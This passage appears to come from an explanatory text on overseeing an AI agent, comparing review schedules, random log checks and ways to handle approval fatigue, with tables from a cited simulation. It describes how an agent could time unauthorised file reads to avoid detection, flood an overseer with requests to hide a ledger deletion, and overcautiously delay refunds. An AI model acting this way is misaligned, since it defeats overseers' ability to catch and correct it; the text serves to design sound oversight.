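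If reviews sometimes miss violations, a cap on the interval between reviews no longer guarantees the same limit on the delay. With a miss rate of one quarter and reviews at the ends of weeks 4 and 8, the expected delay for an agent that starts violating on the first day is 5.25 weeks, which is too long to deter it. Moving the reviews to weeks 3.6 and 7.2 reduces the expected delay to 4.8 weeks. The engineer should therefore estimate her miss rate before she schedules the reviews.

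If the agent plans around the other reviews, only the random checks can find log entries before they expire. The agent can read customer files more than a week before a scheduled review, so the entries in the seven-day log expire before the review, and it will not request a review while the log still holds them. The table compares the mixed rule with the others for such an agent. The last column gives the lowest chance of detection that the agent can achieve by choosing when to read the files.

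| Interim reviews | Expected delay for false invoices (weeks) | Chance of finding a brief unauthorised look at files |
|---|---|---|
| Two, chosen by the agent | 12 | 0% |
| Two, announced | 4 | 0% |
| Two, secret, on the dates that minimise the delay | 2.6 | 0% |
| An average of two, at a constant hazard rate | 5.2 | 15% |
| Two announced ledger reviews, plus an average of eight random log checks | 4 | 49% |

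The figure for secret reviews is zero because the draw that minimises the delay never puts a review later than week 9.4, and at the end of week 12 the log goes back only to week 11. An agent that knows the method can read the files between weeks 9.4 and 11 without any risk of being caught. The best draw for lasting evidence can therefore be useless when the evidence fades.

The mixed rule needn't take much more time than announced reviews alone. If a ledger review takes eight hours and a log check takes one, the mixed rule takes 24 hours in total, compared with 16 for the two ledger reviews. Spending the extra eight hours on a third ledger review instead would cut the delay in detecting false invoices from four weeks to three, but the agent could still read files between reviews.

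The log-checking program also has to ignore the agent's requests, or the agent could gain a period without checks by asking for a review. Requested reviews are for steps that cause immediate harm, such as deleting the old ledger.

### Agents that ask too often

An agent that can ask for reviews at any time may ask for too many, either out of excess caution or to exhaust the engineer's attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both regard approval fatigue, in which people approve requests by reflex, as a core weakness of this kind of oversight. It also warns of attacks designed to cause such fatigue.

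Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect with 125 coding-agent actions chosen to be hard to judge. An automated guard scored each action for risk and forwarded the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer was perfectly reliable up to a set number of requests. Each request beyond that lowered its reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to forward | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard forwards everything |
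|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Forwarding everything was worse in all three cases. The simulated reviewer also became more likely to approve a harmful action that came after many harmless requests. A guard that forwarded fewer routine actions delayed this effect but did not prevent it. Turan assumed the pattern of fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so the exact percentages are of little use to a real engineer. The results still show that if attention declines even fairly quickly, an overseer can become less safe by agreeing to review more actions.

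The engineer could penalise needless requests for review, but she would first have to decide which requests are needless. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the simulated reviewers agreed only moderately on which actions were dangerous. A penalty might also teach the agent not to ask for review when it should.

A limit on the time she spends on requests is simpler. Suppose she can examine 20 requests over the twelve weeks and picks them at random if there are more. If the agent makes about 49 requests that cover nearly all of its ten risky steps, she can expect to see four of the risky steps. If it asks about all 1,000 steps, she can expect to see 0.2, the same as if she had picked 20 steps at random without any requests. Flooding can therefore remove the benefit of requests, but it doesn't leave her worse off than having none, provided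 she keeps the time for scheduled and random reviews separate and isn't too tired to do them properly.

The overseer also has to decide what happens to requests she does not reach. If the agent may go ahead after a day without an answer, it can flood her with requests so that she misses the one to delete the ledger, then delete it the next day. If irreversible steps have to wait for her decision, flooding only delays the agent's own work, but an overcautious agent could leave customers without refunds for weeks. She can shorten the queue by reviewing a plan that covers many steps before the agent starts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes this as one alternative to approving single actions.

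The engineer may not notice that she has begun to approve requests by reflex. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that such overload can exist long before it causes a failure, and that overseers may gradually lose the skills they need to judge an agent's work. A colleague could test her by slipping a few requests with known errors into the queue. If she approves them, her miss rate has risen, and she should have fewer routine requests sent to her before she adds any more reviews.
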